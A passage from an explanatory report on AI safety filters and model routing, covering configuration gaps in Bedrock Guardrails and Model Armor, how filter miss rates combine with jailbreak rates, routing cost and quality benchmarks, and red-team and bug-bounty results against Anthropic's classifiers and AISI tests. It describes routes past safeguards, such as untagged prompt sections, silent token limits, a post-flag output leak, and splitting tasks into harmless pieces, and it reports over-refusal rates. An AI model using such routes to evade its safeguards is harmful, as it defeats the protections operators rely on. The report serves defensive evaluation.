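Amazon Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), leaves more to the customer. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that a customer creates a guardrail and then specifies it when calling a model. Bedrock runs all the configured checks on the input in parallel. If any check flags the input, the user gets a standard message instead of the model's answer. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the answer and can block it or mask sensitive details such as an address. Bedrock skips these checks when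 a call doesn't specify a guardrail, unless an administrator has made one compulsory.

AWS updates the models behind these filters automatically. Customers get defences against new attacks without doing anything, but a filter may behave differently from when they tested it. AWS advises them to keep testing.

Since April 2026, Amazon Bedrock administrators have been able to impose a guardrail on every model call in an account or a whole organisation (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). If the organisation, the account and the individual call each have a guardrail, all three apply. Where they overlap, the strictest rule applies (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026). An application developer can therefore add rules but can't weaken the organisation's. If a model doesn't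 support guardrails, the call returns an error instead of going through unfiltered.

With the right settings this is a universal filter, at least for models on Bedrock, but other settings leave gaps. An administrator can exclude particular models, and has to set up account-level enforcement separately in every region. Callers can also tag the parts of a prompt for the filter to read. This saves work when a prompt contains long passages that someone has already checked, but a caller could leave the harmful part untagged. AWS tells administrators to set the policy to "ignore" these tags if they want to prevent that. The sample policy beneath that advice uses "honor" instead, so an administrator who copied it would let callers choose what the filter reads.

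A guardrail can also run in detect mode, where it reports what it finds without blocking anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for trials.

Google's Model Armor is a separate screening service. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it works with applications on Google Cloud or other clouds, so one set of rules could cover models from several providers. *Protect AI applications with Model Armor*, also from Google Cloud, describes the basic arrangement, in which the application sends the user's prompt to Model Armor and gets back a report of any violations. The application's code determines what happens next, so a poorly written application could ignore the report. In August 2025, Google Cloud described a tighter integration with its Vertex AI platform, in which Model Armor blocked violations directly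 for Google's own Gemini models.

Administrators can set minimum rules, called floor settings, for a whole organisation, a folder or a single project. According to a mid-2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*, the lower-level setting takes precedence when these conflict. This is nearly the reverse of Amazon's rule. A project's settings could override the organisation's stricter ones, so the protection depends on who has permission to change the project's settings. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes AI testing tools, adds that customers can't disable the filter for child sexual abuse material. The other filters can block content or only inspect it.

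In June 2025, Google Cloud's stated limits for Model Armor were 2,000 tokens for jailbreak detection and 10,000 for its filters on harmful content. Beyond these limits, detection became less accurate but the service returned no error, so an operator would have had no sign of the problem. Coding sessions and long documents can easily exceed 2,000 tokens.

### The same filter, unequal safety

Even if a filter worked exactly as configured, it would leave a gap between the tiers. Let *J* be the share of jailbreak prompts that a model answers harmfully, and *m* the share of those answers that the filter misses. The user receives a harmful answer to a share *m* × *J* of the jailbreak prompts.

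In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, *J* was 76% for Mixtral and 10.4% for GPT-4o. The table shows how different miss rates would change those figures.

| Filter | Weak model (Mixtral) | Strong model (GPT-4o) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 10.4% | 7.3 |
| Misses 10% on both | 7.6% | 1.04% | 7.3 |
| Misses 1% on both | 0.76% | 0.10% | 7.3 |
| Misses 1.4% on Mixtral, 10% on GPT-4o | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1 |

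A filter with the same miss rate on both models multiplies their harmful-answer rates by the same number, so the ratio between those rates doesn't change. To make Mixtral as safe as the filtered GPT-4o, the operator would need a filter that missed only about 1.4% of Mixtral's harmful answers. That would usually require stricter rules on the weak tier, which would block more harmless requests there, and the filter would no longer be universal. Stricter rules on both tiers would make both safer but leave the ratio unchanged.

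The difference between the two models matters as well as the ratio. A filter that misses 10% cuts that difference from 65.6 percentage points to about 6.6, so an attacker gains much less from a downgrade. In the most effective rerouting attack that Zhang and colleagues measured, the same filter would cut the rise in harmful answers from about 31 percentage points to about 3. Mixtral with any filter that misses less than 13.7% would also be safer than GPT-4o without a filter.

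Attackers can partly offset the filter by trying repeatedly. If someone tried ten different jailbreaks with independent chances of working, at least one would succeed about 55% of the time against the filtered Mixtral and 10% of the time against the filtered GPT-4o.

These figures apply a 10% miss rate to the prompts that each model answers. Operators more often know the filter's miss rate on a general set of harmful prompts. Multiplying that rate by *J* assumes independence, so that the filter is no more likely to miss a prompt that gets past the model than any other prompt. This assumption is optimistic, because a disguise that gets past a model may well get past a filter too.

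An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts include 900 plain ones and 100 well-disguised ones. The strong model answers 6% of the plain prompts and half of the disguised ones, or 104 in total. The filter misses 5% of the plain prompts and 55% of the disguised ones, or 10% overall. If the filter's misses were independent of the model's answers, about 10 harmful answers would get through. But 50 of the 104 answers are to disguised prompts, and the filter misses 27 or 28 of those. It also misses two or three of the plain prompts that the model answers, so about 30 harmful answers get through, three times the estimate.

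The weak model's figure would change less. If Mixtral answered 76% of both groups, 76 harmful answers would still get through, as in the simple calculation. The ratio between the models would fall from 7.3 to about 2.5, but only because the strong model would produce more harmful answers than in that calculation.

### Safeguards that vary by model or customer

Some developers deliberately give different models or customers different filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Microsoft, which offers both on Foundry, says Fable 5 has extra classifiers on its inputs and outputs that may refuse requests covered by "dual-use safeguard policies". Mythos 5 is available only to customers Anthropic approves, with priority for defensive cybersecurity.

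The split probably exists because some help is dual-use, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. A security team looking for flaws in its own software may send the same request as someone planning to break into it. A filter that reads only the request can't tell them apart, so it has to either block the security team or help the attacker. Anthropic can learn more by checking who the customer is. The level of safeguards then depends on the account, and rewording a request can't change it.

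Customers with access to Mythos still face its trained refusals, as the earlier results for Mythos 5.1 showed.

When Fable 5's classifiers refuse a request, the service returns a successful response marked as a refusal, not an error. This helps services that run several models, because a system that automatically retries errors on another model wouldn't normally pass the refused request to one that might answer it.

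A model's capability is another reason to vary the filter. Earlier, the expected harm from a request was *p* × *h*, the chance that a model gives harmful help multiplied by the harm its help would enable. With a filter this becomes *m* × *p* × *h*, and two tiers are equally risky when

$$\frac{m_w}{m_s} = \frac{p_s\,h_s}{p_w\,h_w}$$

GPT-4o (the strong tier) and Mixtral (the weak tier) give about equally harmful help with a scam letter, so Mixtral needs a filter that misses about a seventh as much as GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o's help with a cyberattack were 7.3 times as harmful as Mixtral's, the same filter would suit both. If it were 20 times as harmful, GPT-4o would need the stricter filter.

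An operator can treat the universal filter as a minimum and add stricter checks for particular models and subjects. Foundry's router already allows something like this, since its pool includes Fable 5.1. If that model keeps Fable 5's extra classifiers, both the customer's shared filter and Anthropic's classifiers check the requests routed to it. For requests routed to Haiku 4.5, the only safeguards are the shared filter and the model's trained refusals.

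## What do the two defences cost in quality, money and delay?

Content-blind routing gives up whatever skill the operator's router had at matching requests to models. In benchmarks, that skill adds nothing on some tests and a few percentage points on others, although regaining a few points can be expensive. A universal safety filter doesn't affect the choice of model, but it needs extra computation, can delay the answer and blocks some harmless requests.

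### The random router as a baseline

Researchers have often measured content-blind routing without treating it as a defence. To evaluate a new router, they compare it with a random router, which picks a model by chance and so ignores the text. *SeLMRoute* (September 2026) still used this baseline, along with the best single model.

When Ong and colleagues introduced the RouteLLM routers in 2024, they reported a measure called the performance gap recovered. Let *A*<sub>w</sub>, *A*<sub>s</sub> and *A*<sub>R</sub> be the test scores of the weak model, the strong model and the routed system. Then

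$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_R - A_w}{A_s - A_w}$$

PGR is 0 if the system matches the weak model and 1 if it matches the strong one. A random router that sends a share *s* of requests to the strong model has an expected score of *s* · *A*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *s*) · *A*<sub>w</sub>, so its expected PGR is *s*. For example, sending half the requests to the strong model at random recovers half the gap on average. A router that reads requests improves on random routing only if it recovers a larger share of the gap than the share of requests it sends to the strong model.

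### Four routers and a coin toss

The tests that Zhang and colleagues ran before their attacks allow this comparison. On 100 school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 58 and Mixtral 14, so a coin toss between them should score about 36. The four RouteLLM routers, which also sent half the problems to each model, did about as well:

| Method | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LLM scorer | 33 | 43% |
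| BERT classifier | 34 | 45% |
| Coin toss (calculated) | 36 | 50% |
| Matrix factorisation | 38 | 55% |
| Similarity ranking | 38 | 55% |
| Perfect choice, same split (calculated) | at least 58 | at least 100% |

The routers averaged 35.75. The coin toss's score would typically change by about three points if it were repeated, so none of the four results is clearly different from chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage, but these routers were far from choosing perfectly.

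Shafran and colleagues tested the same four routers on the 72 open-ended MT-Bench questions and found that they did slightly better than chance. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10, giving the strong model an average of 8.5 and the weak one 7.6. The routers sent more than half the questions to the strong model, so the fair comparison is a random router that sends it the same share.

| Router | Sent to strong model | Score | Random router, same share |
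|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 81% | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 58% | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| BERT classifier | 67% | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| LLM scorer | 57% | 8.3 | 8.1 |

The advantage is 0.1 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, measured on few questions and with scores rounded to one decimal place. On the study's MMLU questions, three of the four routers did worse than a random router would have. The study's maths results are hard to use because they seem inconsistent. The strong model's listed score is 57%, but the system scored 63% to 67% when an attack sent nearly every problem to that model. The listed score may come from a different set of problems.

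Both studies also set a separate threshold for each test, so the routers could not benefit from telling one kind of request from another, which they may be better at. In a real service, a router could send maths to the strong model and small talk to the weak one. When Shafran and colleagues used a threshold calibrated on ordinary chat, about 98% of the MMLU and maths questions went to the strong model. That would have helped with maths, but on MMLU, where their two models were only two points apart, it would mostly have raised the cost.

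### Equal-cost comparisons

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, comes closer to mixed traffic. It ran 13 large models on ten tests covering maths, coding, factual questions, following instructions and using software tools. It trained the routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

Picking one of the 13 models at random for each question gave an average score of 53.5%, while using GPT-5 for every question gave 66.0%. The best router scored 68.6%, about 15 points above random choice but under three points above GPT-5 alone. The 15-point gap greatly overstates the quality lost by ignoring the text, because some of the models were both worse and more expensive than others, and an operator wouldn't choose uniformly among them.

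A more realistic content-blind system would mix two well-chosen models. Qwen3-235B, a cheap open model, scored 55.7% on the test questions and cost $6.93 to run, compared with $125.60 for GPT-5. These figures appear to be total bills, although the study labels them as dollars per million tokens. The corresponding figures for the full set of questions add up to the study's reported spending. A random mix of the two models can cost any amount in between, depending on GPT-5's share of the questions. The table compares each of several routers with the random mix that costs the same. One of them, Avengers-Pro, sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and chooses a model for each group from past results. Its settings trade accuracy against cost.

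| Router | Cost | Accuracy | Random mix at the same cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers-Pro, low-cost setting | $14.44 | 60.4% | 56.4% |
| HybridLLM | $18.65 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| FrugalGPT | $59.15 | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Avengers-Pro, middle setting | $87.34 | 66.2% | 62.7% |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | $111.26 | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, high-accuracy setting | $123.62 | 68.6% | 65.8% |

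The best routers beat the random mix by three or four points, while FrugalGPT did slightly worse than the mix. Avengers-Pro achieved 60.4% for $14.44. To match that score, the random mix would have to send 45% of questions to GPT-5 and would cost about $61, more than four times as much.

OpenRouter's commercial router did much worse. It scored 49.7% on the nine tests it could take and cost $82. Random choice among the study's own models would have scored 55.0% on those tests for about $43. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenRouter chose from a different set of models that the researchers couldn't change, though that set included GPT-5. Still, a router that reads requests isn't guaranteed to choose better than one choosing at random.

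### Choosing by product

Giving each product its own model is also content-blind, and the benchmark suggests that it could recover most of what random routing loses. Li and colleagues calculated that using the best single model for each of the ten tests, chosen with hindsight, would score 69.2% for $126.26, slightly above the best router at nearly the same cost.

A fixed assignment could also work on a small budget. Suppose an operator used DeepSeek-V3.1 for science questions and software repairs, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B for coding contests, GLM-4.6 for tasks that use software tools, and the ordinary Qwen3-235B for everything else. Calculated from the published scores, the result would be 61.5% for $16.13, close to the low-cost setting of Avengers-Pro on both measures. The fixed assignment has an advantage in this comparison because it was chosen using the same results on which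 it is judged. The router had a smaller advantage because it had trained on other questions from the same ten tests.

The RouteLLM router's results in this benchmark support the same conclusion. It scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5 on eight of the ten tests. Nearly all its improvement over GPT-5 came from the other two, SimpleQA and ArenaHard, where Qwen3-235B was better and cheaper. An operator who assigned Qwen to those two tests and GPT-5 to the rest would have gained about one point of the router's 1.7-point improvement. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that much of the benefit of routing may come from recognising broad subjects, such as maths and code, rather than from fine judgments about individual questions.

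Content-blind routing may therefore reduce quality very little for a company whose coding assistant and customer-service bot are separate products. A general chatbot gets all kinds of requests through one text box, and neither the account nor the product indicates which kind is coming next. Ignoring the text could reduce its quality the most, unless users choose a suitable model themselves.

### Why better routers have gained so little

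*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks without considering cost. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, but the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which always chose a model that answered correctly if there was one. The study didn't include a random router, so it can't show how much any of these methods gained by reading requests.

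The gains are limited partly because the routers mostly learned which models were good overall, and kept choosing those models even for questions that only a few models answered correctly. Two leading routers could choose different models for up to 70% of questions and still score almost the same, because each got about as many questions right that the other got wrong. When Lu and colleagues expanded the training data more than tenfold and retrained eight routers with a larger text model, average accuracy rose by only 1.24 points. The wording of a question may not reveal which model will get it right.

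In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) found a similar limit with eight small models on four tests. The best text-reading routers gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over the best fixed model, whereas choosing the best model for each question would have gained 9.7 to 30.7. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals for three of the routers, adjusted for picking the best performer after seeing the results, and on every test the interval included zero. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, and on school maths the interval ran from zero to 20.9 points, so the results don't establish whether the routers were useful. The models were also small and old, and the gaps between them may not resemble those between the tiers of a commercial service in 2026.

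### What blind routing saves

Without a text-reading router, requests reach the model sooner. Zhang and colleagues timed the four RouteLLM routers on their own equipment:

| Router | Time per request |
|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0.04 seconds |
| LLM scorer | 0.21 seconds |
| Matrix factorisation | 1.66 seconds |
| Similarity ranking | 8.00 seconds |

Looking up an account's plan or drawing a random number takes far less than a millisecond, so content-blind routing would save nearly all of this time. Users wouldn't notice a 0.04-second delay, but eight seconds could easily be longer than a fast model takes to answer a simple question.

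The two slow figures probably depend heavily on the set-up. Shafran and colleagues timed each router on groups of about 33 texts. Their figures work out at roughly 0.02 seconds per text for the BERT classifier, 0.21 for the LLM scorer, 0.25 for matrix factorisation and 1.1 for similarity ranking. The BERT and LLM figures are close to the timings of Zhang and colleagues, while the other two are about seven times faster. Processing texts in groups may explain part of the difference. Similarity ranking also relies on an embedding from OpenAI, so some of its time may be spent waiting for OpenAI's server.

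A router's own speed affects delay less than the speed of the model it picks. On a test of tasks that use software tools, Li and colleagues estimated that GLM-4.6 took 32 seconds and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B took 262 seconds, although the two had similar accuracy and cost. A text-reading router could try to reserve slow models for requests that need them, but a random router would sometimes make a user wait minutes for an answer that a faster model could have given in seconds.

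Random routing also keeps the bill steadier, which can be worth a lot. At the late-2026 prices given earlier, splitting a million typical requests evenly between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna costs $14,175. If users' questions changed and a text-reading router began sending 98% of them to Astra, as happened with the chat-calibrated threshold in Shafran and colleagues' tests, the bill would rise to $27,447. With a random router, the bill would rise only if questions or answers got longer.

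### What a filter costs to run

A filter always adds some computation because it reads text that the main model also reads or writes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what was allowed. The two classifiers increased the computation needed to run the main model by 23.7%.

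*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's successor to its 2025 system, reduces computation by checking in two stages. The first stage, which can use a probe, screens all the traffic with little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier. Anthropic reports that the full system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. That single classifier differs in design from the 2025 system, so dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead by 40 wouldn't give the new overhead.

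These percentages apply to a filter paired with a particular model. If an operator put the 2025 classifiers, unchanged, on a model that cost a tenth as much to run, the overhead would be 237%. A universal filter therefore adds the largest percentage to the cost of the cheapest tier. At a flat price of $0.05 per million tokens, a filter adds 12.5% to a tier priced at $0.40 per million tokens, but only 0.5% to one priced at $10.

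The next table applies that price to the OpenAI models from the earlier cost comparison. The filter reads each 1,000-token request and 500-token answer once, so filtering a million exchanges costs $75, whichever model answers.

| Model | A million requests, unfiltered | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $28,000 | 0.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $7,000 | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $3,500 | 2.1% |
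| GPT-6 Luna | $350 | 21.4% |

For a service that splits its traffic evenly between Astra and Luna, the filter would increase the total bill by only about 0.5%. But for a free product that runs entirely on Luna, a filter that cost $0.20 per million tokens would increase the bill by 86%. This gives operators a financial reason to use a weaker filter on the cheap tier, or none at all, which would make a downgrade more useful to an attacker.

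An operator that replaces a text-reading router with a content-blind one can put some of the savings towards a filter. A filter the size of RouteLLM's LLM scorer would need roughly as much computation as the scorer if it read only the request. An operator that had been using that scorer to route requests might therefore pay little extra to adopt both defences, though also checking answers would cost more.

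### Waiting for the first words

A filter that checks an answer before showing it delays the first words, because the user has to wait while the model writes the text to be checked. Let *t* be the time before the model starts writing, *v* its writing speed in tokens per second, *b* the number of tokens the filter checks at once and *c* the time each check takes. The first words then appear after

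$$t + \frac{b}{v} + c$$

Suppose a model starts writing after half a second and produces 50 tokens per second, and each check takes 0.2 seconds, about as long as the LLM scorer took to read a request. The table shows the wait for a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token request, and how much text the filter reads if it restarts from the beginning of the exchange at every check.

| When the filter checks | First words appear after | Tokens the filter reads |
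|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.5 seconds | 0 |
| Once, at the end | 10.7 seconds | 1,500 |
| Every 100 tokens | 2.7 seconds | 6,500 |
| Every 20 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 31,500 |

Checking small batches greatly reduces the wait because the filter can check one batch while the model writes the next. The user gets the whole answer only a fraction of a second late. But at $0.05 per million tokens, checking every 20 tokens would cost $1,575 per million requests, more than four times the price of Luna's answers.

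A filter can avoid most of this repeated computation by storing its earlier calculations and reading only the new tokens. The answer classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* works this way. After each new token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service can stop the answer if the estimate gets too high. The user may already have seen the beginning of a harmful answer, but the operator accepts this small risk so that users wait much less.

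Checking only the request causes less delay. The filter and the model can start at the same time, and if the filter finishes before the model produces its first word, the filter adds no delay. The operator pays for some wasted computation when the filter blocks a request the model has already started to answer.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Even a low rate of false positives, which are harmless requests that a filter blocks, can affect many people. On real user traffic, the 2025 classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the 2026 system, or 500 per million. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so there may be slightly fewer false positives.

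Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless even when the filter is accurate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those while blocking 0.05% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 85% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

False positives also accumulate when an agent makes many model calls to complete one task. If each call has an independent 0.05% chance of a false block, a task with 100 calls has a 4.9% chance of at least one. At 0.38% per call, the chance is 32%. Real errors would probably cluster in certain subjects, so most tasks would face a lower risk than these figures suggest, though the risk could be considerably higher for work in medicine or computer security.

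Results for open guard models show how much a filter's false-positive rate can depend on how someone uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested two of Meta's models, Prompt-Guard-86M and Llama-Guard-3-1B, as detectors of rerouting attacks. Prompt Guard flagged nearly every harmless question. They counted a request as flagged if Prompt Guard labelled it either a jailbreak or an injection, and the injection label may be a poor fit for ordinary questions that users type themselves.

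Llama Guard's results imply that it flagged about half of the harmless questions, including many school maths problems. It is designed to recognise unsafe subjects, so a rate that high looks more like a problem with the test than its normal behaviour. Neither result is a good estimate of how these models would behave in a properly configured service, but an operator who copied the set-up would block a large share of its users. Testing the filter on a sample of the service's own harmless traffic would reveal the problem before launch.

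The same researchers built a detector for rerouting attacks, which took 0.009 seconds per request and had an average false-positive rate below 2.5% across four sets of questions. At 2.5%, it would block 25,000 harmless requests per million. On a separate set of 11,421 questions that the routers considered difficult, it was wrong about 4% of the time, or 40,000 times per million. These mistakes would mostly affect the people who most needed the strong model. An operator using content-blind routing wouldn't need this detector.

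## How well do safety filters hold up under attack?

Jailbreaks take much more time and resources to find when a system has the best filters, but determined attackers still find some. In Anthropic's best result, a filter let through one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. But by the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had got past the safeguards of every system it had examined. Most of the detailed evidence comes from filters that guard one model and cover one subject, usually weapons, so it may not apply to a filter that covers several models and every kind of harmful request.

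### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's two studies of its Constitutional Classifiers give the fullest account of how people attack a filter in a test. Both used red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find out how it fails. The red-teamers asked only about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed help with nearly every question in a subject.

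Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain this focus with a rough model. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The model assumes that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The most successful red-teamer in their test got full detail on six of ten questions. If the other four answers had half the detail, the average chance of success per step would be

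$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

With an unprotected model, someone would complete ten steps about 60% of the time, compared with 7% for the red-teamer's partial jailbreaks. For twenty steps, the figures are 36% and 0.5%. This calculation may exaggerate the difference, because it treats every step as independent and equally hard and ignores the possibility of fixing a mistake by asking again. It also applies only to long projects, not to tasks that need a single answer, such as writing one scam letter.

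### The first bug bounty

Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They knew the system's design, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

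To decide what counted as a break, the researchers collected answers from a version of Claude without safety training and turned them into a list of key facts for each question. A language model then scored the red-teamers' answers against these lists. An answer counted as a break if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average.

None of the 113 reports broke all ten questions. Nine broke more than six, but when the researchers required full detail, none broke more than five. The questions varied greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports broke the easiest and only four broke the hardest, so a different set of ten could have produced a noticeably better or worse result.

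One report did appear to break all ten. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag. A good classifier can therefore fail because of how an operator connects it.

The filter in this test was too strict for a real product, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a much more permissive version, which added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. It trained that version to block help with chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. This version cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to under 5%. The study's best-known results, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and a low rate of false refusals, therefore come from two different filters.

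Sharma and colleagues also reran a tenth of the bounty prompts with parts of the first system removed. Without safety training or filters, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training alone reduced this to 14%, a filter on requests reduced it to 2%, and a second filter on answers reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the filters prevented far more harmful answers than the model's own refusals did. The 16% figure is low because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the original questions to get past the filters, so even an unprotected model often gave nothing harmful.

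### The retest and the redesigns

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had human red-teamers attack a practical filter of the 2025 design, and this time they did find universal jailbreaks. The researchers then tested three new designs with eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

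| Filter | Model guarded | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

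Red-teamers estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design. That design evaluated each answer without the request as context, and some attackers exploited this. The new designs evaluate the request and answer together. The only universal jailbreak found against the first of them took 100 hours.

The "None in the bounty" entry excludes attacks found elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reward programme measures only what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and a better-equipped attacker may do more.

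The last filter has the best result, after an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, but that result depends on a single jailbreak. If the filter had been as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The difference between the last filter and the two in the middle could easily be luck. The guarded models also changed during the series, and Anthropic altered the questions and rewards. The tests are good evidence that the new designs are no worse than the old one and use much less compute, but weaker evidence that each is harder to break than the last.

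Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack method and 32.3% with another, both of which had worked against the 2025 design. But the large gap between the two methods suggests that someone could find another that lowers the score less.

### Why fixed sets of attacks are too easy

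Real attackers see an attempt fail and change the next one, which a fixed set of attacks doesn't test. The permissive 2025 filter stopped over 95% of the automated attacks, and no single technique among them worked on all ten questions. But people who could adapt to a filter of the same design found four techniques that worked on all eight questions in their test. The two tests used different models, and the second covered more kinds of weapon, so the comparison isn't exact.

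The percentage of attacks that a filter blocks can also overstate the percentage of attackers it stops. Suppose a filter blocks 950 of 1,000 known attacks. Someone who picks one at random has a 5% chance of success, but someone who tries them in turn will soon reach one of the 50 that work, and can then reuse it or publish it.

Fixed sets of attacks also get easier over time, because developers train new filters on old attacks. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoided this by testing their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But those red-teamers had been trying to beat other filters and had no chance to learn from the probe's decisions. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about their improved filter, which did well on the bounty prompts, but those prompts weren't written to beat it.

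OpenAI uses both kinds of test. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The first check can show that known weaknesses are still fixed, but only the new rounds could reveal new ones. Researchers, including some at the AI Security Institute, have also published automated methods for finding jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems.

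### Filters on the models of 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, includes a test of undisguised requests. When Fable 5's extra cybersecurity classifiers detect a relevant request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. On cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. The classifiers must therefore have caught most of the tasks on which the stronger model would have outperformed Opus 4.8.

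Anthropic tested its classifiers against disguised requests using its own red team, a bug bounty, and outside testers including AISI. It concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". They are hard to break partly because they block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the company widened the margin for the more capable Fable 5.1.

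A wide margin may not always be necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5* reports that safety classifiers interrupted 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%, while measures of resistance to attack changed little. If those measures relied on fixed attacks, they could have missed a new weakness.

OpenAI already combined trained refusals with classifiers and monitoring on GPT-5.6. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it made Astra's safeguards better at using context from more than one conversation, which could help when an attacker splits a task into harmless-looking pieces.

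The same post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals. If a shared filter then missed 10% of the harmful answers from each model, about 0.9% of the requests would succeed on Astra and 4.1% on Sol.

### What the UK institute found

AISI's results provide a check on the companies' own. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk in December 2025, Davies (2025) reported that the AISI red team he leads had found universal jailbreaks for every leading system it had tested. But the time it needed had risen sharply, for some models from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold, which matches those two figures.

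Protection also varied by subject. Davies reports that a jailbreak took five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their best filters on a few catastrophic risks, so a router that downgrades a request for fraud or harassment may be moving it between models that are both only lightly protected against such requests. A universal filter could have rules on every subject, but it is unlikely to withstand attack on all of them as well as a specialised weapons filter does on one.

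More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies reports that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and he attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. He also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. An operator with an open model in its pool therefore has the most to gain from adding a filter.

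By May 2026, the team had also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says the team obtained hacking tips in about six hours.

An ordinary attacker might need longer, because the institute often has help. For the institute's 2025 tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails and access to internal monitors, according to CyberScoop. But outsiders can share the jailbreaks they find, so others can use them without repeating a six-hour search.

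### A theorem about filters

Since testers keep finding ways through, it is natural to ask whether a perfect filter is possible at all. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models it isn't. Let *G* be a source of varied, harmless prompts and *F* a filter that runs significantly faster than the model it guards. They show that there can be a model, and a source *G*′ of prompts that make it produce harmful answers, such that

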